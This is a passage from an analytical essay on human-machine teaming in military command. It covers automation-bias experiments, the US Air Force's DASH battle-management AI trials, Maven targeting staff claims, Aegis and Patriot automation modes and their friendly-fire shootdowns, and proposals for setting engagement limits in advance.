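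There is still good reason to expect some benefit when people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. A second opinion is most useful when the two parties make different mistakes. If the detector takes a hay trailer for a launch rail and the operator reads "launcher, 0.91" before looking, she may see a launch rail too. If she records her own answer first, the software can't influence it, and the staff can treat a disagreement as a sign that the case needs another look.

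But people can also become attached to an answer once they have given it. Some of the naval officers in the TADMUS research kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later. An operator who has typed "trailer" can likewise stick to that answer after seeing a correct warning from the software. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes's shooting-down of the Iranian airliner as an example, because in their account the crew rejected correct output from the Aegis system.

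A designer can ask the operator for something other than a verdict. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it themselves. In the barn example, the screen might prompt the operator to mark every building within the weapon's danger area before it shows her the score. She would then have to look for the farmhouse, which the detector may not have learned to recognise, and she would not yet have a verdict to defend. This suggestion fits the review, but none of the experiments above tested it.

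Either kind of commitment is a formality unless the operator has enough time to think. The Wharton participants' unaided accuracy fell by about 14 points under a 30-second limit, and an operator who has to record a judgement in a few seconds may do little better than guess. If the pipeline nominates sites too fast, asking her to judge first could slow the staff down without giving them a useful second opinion.

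### From volunteers to trained crews

Few of these participants resemble a crew that has worked with one system for months. The 2026 update found that crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other participants did, so online samples may understate how much AI helps people who take the work seriously. Doctors are more like such a crew, since they have long training and their decisions can kill. However, they can usually examine a patient again, and the patient is rarely trying to deceive them, whereas an enemy launcher crew may build a dummy launcher to fool both the detector and its operator.

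The West Point cadets are the closest group to serving soldiers in these experiments, but they were not yet officers. Their survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus worth 0.1% of their course mark. Of those invited, 45% completed it. They worked alone and would not be held responsible for a real strike. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers, any of whom may do better or worse.

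The advice in both the aircraft and the Wharton experiments was wrong about half the time, too often for a real detector to stay in service. Crews usually work with machines that are mostly right, which may make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this applies to crews, the 8% for cadets could be too low for an operator who has just seen 200 correct nominations in a row.

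Training works in the other direction. In her Perry World House article on human-in-the-loop systems, Kahn argues that armed forces have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and practice. They can train people to leave a machine alone as well as to question it. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. A commander could also have crews practise on old cases with planted errors and tell them immediately what they had missed. The third Wharton experiment suggests that this might help, though in operations the staff may wait days to learn whether the barn held a launcher, or never find out.

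Crews may also lose the ability to judge independently if they rarely do it. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy suggesting that physicians who repeatedly rely on AI recommendations could perform worse without them. An armed force that wants operators to catch the detector's mistakes may therefore need them to judge some cases without it, even if those cases take longer.

The order in which a screen shows information is only a small part of the difference between human-centred and machine-centred design. A team that started from a detector can hide its score until the operator has answered, while a team that started from the commander's task may show the warning of an incoming rocket first because it is too urgent to delay. Wilson and colleagues describe many other ways that combinations of people and machines vary, including how much their tasks overlap and how much of their information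 they share.

The experiments also gave the person the same question as the machine, such as whose aircraft this is or what the battery costs. A study of the commander's task might have changed the question, for example from "is this a launcher?" to "can we stop the rockets without hitting the barn?". Kahn and colleagues note that their method also could not measure what people miss when the machine gives no prompt. An operator who judges every nomination before she sees its score is still working through the detector's list, which leaves out any launcher the detector failed to mark.

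## Does either approach make a headquarters faster or better?

In most of those experiments, one person answered one question, usually within a minute or so. In a headquarters, dozens of people pass work to one another over minutes or hours, and a plan that arrives early may wait until somebody has time to read it. This makes trials of AI in planning, intelligence and battle management harder to judge. Most of the public results also come from the organisations that ran the trials.

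### A job in thirteen decisions

Battle managers in the US Air Force direct aircraft and other forces from radar screens. They might plan an airstrike, or find a new base for aircraft after theirs is attacked. Companies had designed software for this work, but officials quoted in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* thought that it relied on flawed or outdated models of the job, which might lead commanders to make bad decisions faster.

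Analysts who had watched American air headquarters in Europe and the Pacific could describe how the staffs worked but not whether they worked well. Colonel Jonathan Zall and his colleagues therefore set out to describe the decisions themselves rather than copy present practice. Zall wanted a model of what battle management must do that would still apply in the 2030s. This partly answers the objection that task analysis preserves old habits.

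The result, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, splits command and control into 52 functions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, each function is a specific choice and the information it requires. Thirteen make up battle management, and each feeds the next. For the barn, "perceive actionable entity" would mean deciding whether to do anything about it, "match effectors" would mean finding the best available weapon, and "generate battle courses of action" would mean planning the route, timing and supporting aircraft.

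The model starts from human decisions, as Chapa recommends, but it leaves out the authority that comes with a particular post, because units can place each function wherever it suits them. General Luke Cropsey, who ran command-and-control purchasing for the Air Force, told AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, that the model describes decisions in a "context-agnostic" way. A battle manager who matches a cyber weapon to a target has only prepared an option for a general, because she has no authority to use the weapon, whereas the same match made by the general is close to an order.

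The model's purpose also falls between the two approaches. Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* reports that Zall wants developers to use it to find decisions that machines can take over, leaving people those that need moral judgement. But the model's functions don't neatly separate these two kinds of decision. "Perceive actionable entity" covers which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Range and fuel may settle what is possible, but what is permissible depends on law and the rules of engagement, and what is desirable on the commander's aims. The Air Force gave developers all three as one function in its first trial.

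### Three trials in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls these trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each ran for about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software teams worked with battle managers to build tools for one function, and tested the tools in simulated battles.

| Trial | Function given to software | Who took part | What the service reported |
|---|---|---|---|
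| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | Average decision time down seven-fold; three times as many valid solutions; errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | Seven software teams; US battle managers | Recommendations in under ten seconds; thirty times as many options; accuracy on a par with people's |
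| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes; 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |

The DASH 1 figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the DASH 2 figures from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and the DASH 3 figures from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Deb Henley works in Air Force public affairs. All of these figures are service claims, published without the number of runs, the spread of the results or the rules for calling a plan valid. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a dataset or technical paper that would let outsiders check them.

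In DASH 1, crews played a scenario with their usual tools before playing similar ones with the new software, so they had already had some practice when they used it. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain, but it may explain part of it. The TADMUS researchers avoided this problem by varying the order.

The speed-up in DASH 2 depends heavily on who is counting and how. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a rate per plan:

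$$\frac{960\ \text{seconds} / 3\ \text{plans}}{8\ \text{seconds} / 10\ \text{plans}} = \frac{320}{0.8} = 400$$

Comparing the two batches as a whole gives a factor of 120. All of these figures measure how quickly software produced recommendations, not how soon a battle manager chose one. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is more useful because it covers the decision time of people and software together.

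More options also mean more to check. If software has the same error rate as people but produces thirty times as many options, it also produces thirty times as many wrong ones. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Spending ten seconds on each would take 50 minutes for a single problem. The software ranked its solutions so that nobody had to check them all, but much of the decision then depends on the ranking, so the important measure is how often the top few are right. Officials have given only overall rates, such as about 70% for one company's tool.

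Claude described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. DASH 3 was a poor test of whether developers had fixed such mistakes, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. Instead, people announced the weather's effects, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

The 97% against 48% result in DASH 3 is the most striking of the series, but Ohlund qualified it in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems went well beyond the crews' normal training. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked under deliberate stress, without their usual classified networks, and with about 20 pages of briefing material that they often forgot or misremembered. The software had the same material,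 but the makers of the best tool had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets beforehand. The result also compares the best of several tools with the crews' overall performance.

These conditions may be fair in one respect, since staffs in a war will face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. Software that stores every missile's range would help them most then. But crews who don't know a weapon are also less able to notice a subtle mistake in a plan that uses it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations.

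### When one step gets faster

Suppose, with invented figures, that a decision takes 60 minutes, of which 40 are human judgement and 20 are searching, calculating and drawing up options. Software cuts the 20 minutes to 2. The whole decision then takes 42 minutes, and the gain is

$$\frac{60}{40 + 2} \approx 1.4$$

The software does its part of the decision ten times faster, in 2 minutes instead of 20, but the 40 minutes of judgement are unchanged, so the whole decision is only 1.4 times faster. Even instant software would make it only 1.5 times faster. Any larger gain requires shortening the judgement. A decision seven times faster would take about 8.6 minutes in total, leaving 6.6 for judgement.

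Cutting the time a staff spends on what it calls judgement is sometimes harmless. Some of that time may go to an officer looking for a fuel figure, which software could find for him with no loss. But some may go to a lawyer asking who lives in a farmhouse before a strike. A team can tell the two apart by studying the decision task, but not by measuring only the total time, which would show the same gain in both cases.

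Other delays don't depend on the staff. If the aircraft needs half an hour to reach the barn, or the commander wants to wait until dark, finishing the plan 18 minutes earlier may only give people more time to check it, though that can still be useful.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three DASH functions in a single workflow. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they finished five or six in that time. This gain is much smaller than the one software achieved on a single step in DASH 2, as expected from the arithmetic. The figures come from one officer after a week's practice, and Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way.

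Researchers collected data on operators' workload at another DASH trial in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The article quotes the trial's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, who concluded that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental capacity, but it gives no figures.

### Who used the chatbot

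Planning a campaign takes longer than directing aircraft and leaves more room for discussion. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where Chapa was on the faculty and Sofia Cantu, a US Army air defence officer, was a student. In four of the college's five planning exercises in 2024–25, a small number of students could use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The evidence comes from surveys of the students and the supplier's records of how much they used the model.

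Students used the model most during mission analysis, the early step in which planners work out what the problem is. They used it less later, but those who kept using it reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students had learned to use it well, but the students may also have been the ones who liked it from the start.

Students also turned to the model more often outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener on it when he played a supply or information planner. In the final exercise, more of them worked in their own specialities and often found its answers redundant. The people who relied on the model most were therefore the least able to catch its mistakes. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people and AI did best together when the person was the better of the two.

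Chapa and Cantu didn't compare the quality of plans made with and without the model, and the college never judged success by whether students produced flawless plans. The trial therefore shows when officers chose to use a chatbot, but not whether it made their planning better or faster.

Chapa and Cantu's main recommendation is to restructure the planning team, with set checkpoints at which planners must bring in AI output. This is in some tension with Chapa's argument that the human task should come first. The students often ignored the model because asking a colleague was easier, and a designer who started from the students' task might therefore have left the model out of some steps. But Chapa and Cantu also want leaders to identify uses where AI has a clear advantage, and they want planners to compare AI recommendations with their own analysis, which stays independent if they write it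 first.

Users can also build the tools themselves. By February 2026, students at another Marine school had done so for an amphibious planning exercise, without a budget or extra staff, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about staff numbers concerns the Maven Smart System, which American forces later used in the war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it. The project began with the technology. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran a Pentagon team that looked for military uses of AI, and he found a willing partner in the corps. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the corps, then set goals for the software in 90-day cycles tied to exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding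 and approving targets, first in simple simulations and eventually with live rounds. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and observed one exercise. The interviews are anonymous, and she cites no source for the staffing comparison. She also doesn't define performance, which could mean the number of targets, the time taken for each, or how often the cell was right.

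The two numbers may not count the same thing. The twenty people made up one cell, but the two thousand may include people elsewhere who supported one. The earlier cell also worked in a war, while the corps was in an exercise. A large reduction in staff is still plausible, since Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual and inefficient. Some of that reduction would come from ordinary software that passes requests between desks and from direct access to satellite data, so AI would not account for all of it.

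Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

A slower pace can still outrun the reviewers. In another invented example, ten reviewers work 12 hours a day and software sends them 1,000 nominations:

$$\frac{10 \times 12 \times 60\ \text{minutes}}{1000} = 7.2\ \text{minutes each}$$

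Suppose an automated search produces 1,000 possible targets for ten reviewers, who each work 12 hours. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can review only 240. The other 760 have to wait, get a shorter review, or never reach a strike. Reviewing all 1,000 properly in the same time would take 42 people, so a headquarters that saves analysts by automating the search may need to reassign some of them as reviewers.

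The reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. If 900 of the sites are in open desert and 100 are near houses, they could spend 4 minutes on each desert site and 36 on each of the others within the same working day. But they would need to know in advance which sites are near houses. If the detector's picture leaves out the farmhouse, they would treat the barn as a desert site and spend only 4 minutes on it.

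### A trial nobody has run

DASH began with a list of human decisions and Maven began with algorithms, but their results can't show which starting point is better because the two projects did different jobs, with different people and different measures of success. No published trial has compared two systems built for the same headquarters task, one from each starting point.

The DASH format would suit such a trial. Half the software teams could spend their first days with battle managers, learning what the managers decide and what they lack, while the other half received the data and started building. Both groups would build software for the same function, to the same deadline. The organisers would assign crews at random, time them from receiving a task to choosing a plan, and ask independent experts to judge the plans. They would also count how often crews accepted a bad recommendation.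 A two-week trial might favour the teams that started building at once, so the organisers would need to repeat the test after several months of changes.

### Does the faster side win?

Many of these projects assume that deciding faster wins battles. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, argue that the 200-year-old organisation of American military staffs is too slow now that AI agents can sense, decide and act in milliseconds. They want smaller, more adaptable staffs that can outpace China. The Air Force likewise calls for making decisions "faster than any adversary" in its statement on the May 2026 trial, reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*.

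A faster headquarters can strike targets before they move. A rocket crew, for example, may drive away minutes after firing, and even a perfect plan is useless once the launcher has gone. Doing routine work faster can also leave more time for judgement. If software plans the route in one minute, the commander can use the rest of the hour to decide whether to strike at all.

According to an argument drawn from Boyd's fuller version of the OODA loop, the advantage comes from better orientation, not from speed itself. A staff that strikes within minutes of each alert is easy to fool with dummy launchers, and the faster it strikes, the more weapons it wastes on them. The officials who commissioned the Transformational Model also worried about making bad decisions faster.

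Software can also improve orientation. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. The trial led him to consider satellites, which might do the job without endangering a crew. Considering such alternatives could matter more than the minutes saved. But he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. By July 2026 Ohlund was saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that crews should face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

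Whether speed pays depends on what the staff would learn by waiting and what a mistake would cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a brigade suspects a hundred launchers. If it strikes each after 10 minutes, it destroys 70 and hits 20 wrong targets. If it waits 40 minutes, some launchers escape, and it destroys 50 but hits only 5 wrong targets. Let a mistaken strike be $k$ times as bad as a correct one is good. The faster staff does better if

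$$70 - 20k > 50 - 5k, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad k < \frac{4}{3}$$

For the commander who sets $k$ at 4, the slower staff does much better. If every launcher is about to fire on the town again, destroying one early is worth more, so $k$ falls and the faster staff may do better.

The published DASH results cover time, options, validity and errors, but not whether the opponent fell behind or who won the simulated battle, so they don't settle the dispute. Waiting is not always possible either, since the crew of a ship may not have time if a missile is seconds away.

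## What if the task is too fast for a person?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the ship at 1 km per second. The crew have to stop it by the time it is 5 km away, so the whole defence has 20 seconds. The interceptor needs 8 of them to reach the missile, and the radar and computers need 4 to form a track and ready the launcher. A person gets what is left:

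$$\frac{25 - 5}{1} - 8 - 4 = 8\ \text{seconds}$$

In eight seconds an officer can react if a colleague shouts that the track is a friendly aircraft, but he can't look up a flight plan or ask another ship. If the missile flies at 2 km per second, the defence has only 10 seconds, and the equipment alone takes 12. If four missiles arrive together at the slower speed and one officer handles them one at a time, he has two seconds for each.

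Designers who start from the human task could describe the decision "should we shoot at this?" in full detail and still find that nobody could make it in time. Better sensors help somewhat. An airborne radar that detected the slower missile at 40 km would give the officer 23 seconds, so a team that began with his decision might ask for earlier warning before a faster screen. But a large enough salvo would use up that time too.

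People who defend computer networks face a similar problem. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The article argues that if an adversary lets software run the whole attack, a defender who has a person review every repair may lose because of the delay. A day is long enough for a person to review one proposed repair, but not thousands of them, and not while an attack is already spreading. Software could cut an infected computer off from the network, and a person could reconnect it an hour later if that was a mistake. The article calls for rules that separate reversible actions like this from irreversible ones.

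If a weapon loses its radio link, the operator may have plenty of time but no way to send an answer. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives the example of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can continue to its target if it loses contact in the last moments before the attack. The Israeli weapon Harpy leaves more to the machine. Its users program an area before launch, and it circles there until it detects a radar to attack.

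### Deciding beforehand

Someone who starts from the human task can reply that the captain should make the decision before those eight seconds begin. Under what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, the captain can decide in advance where, when and against what the ship may fire automatically. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls such decisions "advance control directives" and proposes them as a basis for moral and legal responsibility, though whether people can fairly answer for choices made so far ahead is a separate question. Devitt adds that research on attention has mostly studied people acting in real time, so it tends to recommend better interfaces and seldom a pace of operations that suits human thinking.

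The philosopher Davidovic doubts that picking out one target differs morally in any significant way from drawing a box on a map and defining the targets inside it, if the information is equally good. Where a system works as well or better without a person confirming each target, she is not persuaded that there is a moral reason to add that step. Her condition about the information matters because someone who decides early knows less about the situation. The information is equally good only if the machine can detect whatever would have changed the mind of an operator looking at the target.

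The US Navy's Aegis system is a working example of deciding beforehand. It can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Davidovic writes that it can operate at four levels of autonomy, and that the commander combines "doctrines", which set the type of control for each kind of threat the ship may meet. In a hypothetical case, a captain off a hostile coast might let the system fire by itself at anything approaching low and very fast from land, require her approval for slower aircraft, and forbid automatic fire under an airline route. These settings would express her intent without requiring her to make every decision herself. Feldman and colleagues described how officers and senior sailors prepare such packages of doctrines before a mission.

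It is debatable whether this is a human decision task or a machine loop described as one. Engineers defined the modes and the measurements that distinguish one threat from another, and the captain chooses from what they built. If the software has no category for a slow, low aircraft that might be an ambulance helicopter, she can't make an exception for one. But she is still making a decision that is properly hers, which is how much risk of hitting friendly forces to accept in order to protect her crew.

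A simulator could help show whether the captain understands the mode she has chosen. The testers would describe a contact to her, ask what the ship will do, and then run the case. If she is often wrong, she has chosen a mode without knowing what it does. The testers could also change the situation halfway through and see whether she adjusts the settings in time. Davidovic's brief account of Aegis gives no results from tests like these.

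### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, gives its crews a much cruder choice. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", because the crew have few chances to influence it once it is on. John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could run most of the battle once somebody had given permission. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistaken identity is more likely.

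The Army initially told crews in the 1980s not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became confident in it. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot air-defence system shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. One Patriot crew saw an icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and received no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

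The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two may have counted from different moments. The British inquiry thought that a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the crew had much more room to wait if they had a minute.

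The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, some of which arose far from the battery crew's screen. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types that exist worldwide, when they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery. When the inquiry says that the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was isolated in this way, not that a machine was acting by itself.

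FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. US Central Command concluded that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In the British account, people decided to launch that missile. Their decision did not protect the Tornado because they had almost no other information to check the machine's conclusion against.

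Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at a battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

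Commanders had added this human check to gain more control. The director understood "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, but the order took the system out of standby, which was the only thing preventing a launch. A designer who had asked the director what each order meant might have found this mismatch in an afternoon.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unfair because crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Meanwhile, the Air Force had forbidden Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to get permission.

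### Why a rare error did so much harm

As a missile defence, Patriot did well in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Patriot units engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and two of the US units' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft:

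$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000} \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%$$

Patriot units fired at roughly one friendly sortie in 20,000, yet nearly one in five of their engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The first figure is rough because some sorties never came near a Patriot radar and others passed several. Still, the two figures show how a small error rate becomes a serious problem when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

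The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also found that IFF had performed very badly and that air defence systems shared too little information, problems that changing the operator's role would not fix.

Hawley traces the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automate what they can and operators' roles are a by-product. He says Patriot's developers paid little explicit attention to which jobs remained for people, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. His account comes close to defining machine-centred design, and is probably the best evidence in air defence that such design can go wrong. Hawley had been warning about Patriot for a decade, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the Defense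 Science Board's recommendation on operator control agrees with his.

Even so, he writes in *Patriot Wars* that human-factors specialists are better at telling designers how to avoid such errors once a prototype exists. His experience therefore doesn't support fully describing the human task before anyone builds a machine. He complains that military procurement officials fix the requirements at the start and test the system only when it is nearly complete, when little can change.

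### A van and a warship

Patriot and Aegis crews also had very different workplaces. Two people in a van conducted Patriot's engagements. After 2003 the Army tried out a new command cell that Hawley compares to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team works under the ship's commander. The Army hoped the cell would help the people who decide to fire better understand what was in the air.

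The difficulty lay in the organisation as well as the van. Patriot's culture had emphasised "trusting the system without question", and its training had emphasised routine drills. Army personnel practices put inexperienced soldiers in key posts and, as Hawley wrote in 2017, still moved operators on before they became proficient. He contrasts Patriot units with high-reliability organisations, which stay wary of their own equipment and keep looking for small errors. His examples include nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, but not Aegis cruisers.

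They would not obviously qualify. The Vincennes carried Aegis when it shot down an airliner. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired on two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman as they returned from a mission over the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the findings of the Navy's inquiry, many of which resemble those from 2003. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but people assumed they were working. The cruiser's team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and had labelled both jets "unknown". The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.

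The battle watch captain gave no order to stop until nearly five minutes after the first report of an engagement. That is far longer than anything in the time budget above, yet the people involved didn't use it well. Seck doesn't report which control mode the ship was in, so we can't tell from this case whether Aegis's modes helped or hurt. But the case does show that having a choice of modes doesn't replace knowing which aircraft are in the sky.

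### When people can't keep up

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think putting people inside machine-speed systems will spoil the systems. Their War Room essay uses a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they can't wrap. The supervisor sees none unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster.

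In the military version, sensors and autonomous weapons produce more decisions than people can handle, and a queue forms. Each delay makes the decisions behind it more out of date. Colleagues are too busy to help, and giving up goes against military culture, so people improvise. Hill and Gerras describe three ways of doing it:

- They bundle many small decisions into one. The officer with four missiles and eight seconds could press a single button for all of them, which gives him eight seconds for the group instead of two for each. If one of the four is a friendly aircraft, he has approved that shot too.
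- They accept the machine's recommendations without checking them as the procedure requires.
- They change the settings without permission, for example by asking for a summary instead of the full data, or by letting the software handle more cases alone.

All three leave a person officially in the loop who no longer knows much about what they are approving. Hill and Gerras also worry that a small local change can spread unexpectedly through a closely connected system, though this is a prediction and they report no experiment. In 2003, a standby order changed how crews used Patriot, and the change combined with automatic mode in a way that the tactical director did not expect. This is only a partial example, because commanders made the change openly and to slow the system down.

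Patriot crews also rarely faced a rush of work. They encountered nine enemy missiles in a month, and the general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automating more of the work is a reasonable answer to overload, but it would make the boredom worse.

The essay is a weak objection to prior control, because a captain who set the limits the night before does not have to keep up with the machine. Hill and Gerras also do not weigh the harm done by human delay against the harm done by a machine that quickly makes the wrong decision.

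### Putting the commander's wishes into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University take the idea of deciding beforehand much further. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, since algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would therefore translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights in the software that would shape every automated decision.

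They describe this in the language of signals. $A(f)$ is the system's behaviour, sorted by how quickly its parts change. The commander's intent, policy limits and long-term aims change slowly, so they have a low frequency $f$. Reactions to local conditions have a high one. A weighting function $W(f)$ strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and the acceptable risk. In its simplest form, the result would be

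$$S(f) = W(f)\,A(f)$$

An equaliser does the same to a recording when it turns down the treble and leaves the bass alone. Near an airline route, a commander might keep $W$ at 1 for the standing aim of protecting the ship and lower it to 0.2 for quick reactions to new contacts.

The analogy works for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as how far a drone strays from its patrol area, but it works badly for firing, because a ship either launches a missile or doesn't. The software has to use a threshold to turn a weight into yes or no, and the commander needs to know where that threshold is. Annett and Giordano plan to add fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true, but the same threshold would still have to be set. Their notation is also inconsistent, since $S(f)$ is the system's actual behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram. They give no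 worked example and report no test.

DeWees and colleagues propose that a commander give each outcome a number of points. This starts from the human task in the sense that it begins with what the commander wants. But they write that authority moves from decisions in real time to "the design and calibration of decision environments", and the people who calibrate software are usually engineers. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were also a human choice, built in beforehand. The crew in Kuwait had not made that choice, and it was wrong for their war. The points at least give the commander something she can read and dispute.

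An April 2026 version of the idea by Annett and Giordano gives people a larger role, with mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, outputs that people can inspect, and logs they can audit. A checkpoint would be useless in the eight seconds before a missile hits, but it could work before the ship attacked the launch site on land, when the captain might have several minutes.

### When the sky changes

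Every decision made in advance includes a forecast. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a captain allows automatic fire on a day when 20 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft approach the ship. The system recognises every missile and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles, so on average it fires 20 times at missiles and 0.1 times at friendly aircraft. More than 99% of its shots are at missiles. The next day, with the same software and setting, one missile and 200 friendly aircraft approach. The system fires once at the missile and, on average, twice at friendly aircraft, so only a third of its shots are at missiles.

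The captain could include the forecast in the permission for automatic fire, so that it lapses at dawn, after two launches, or once more than 20 friendly aircraft are nearby. Time and launches are easy to count, but the system has to recognise friendly aircraft before it can count them. A limit based on friendly aircraft might have failed along with IFF and the data link on the night the Gettysburg fired.

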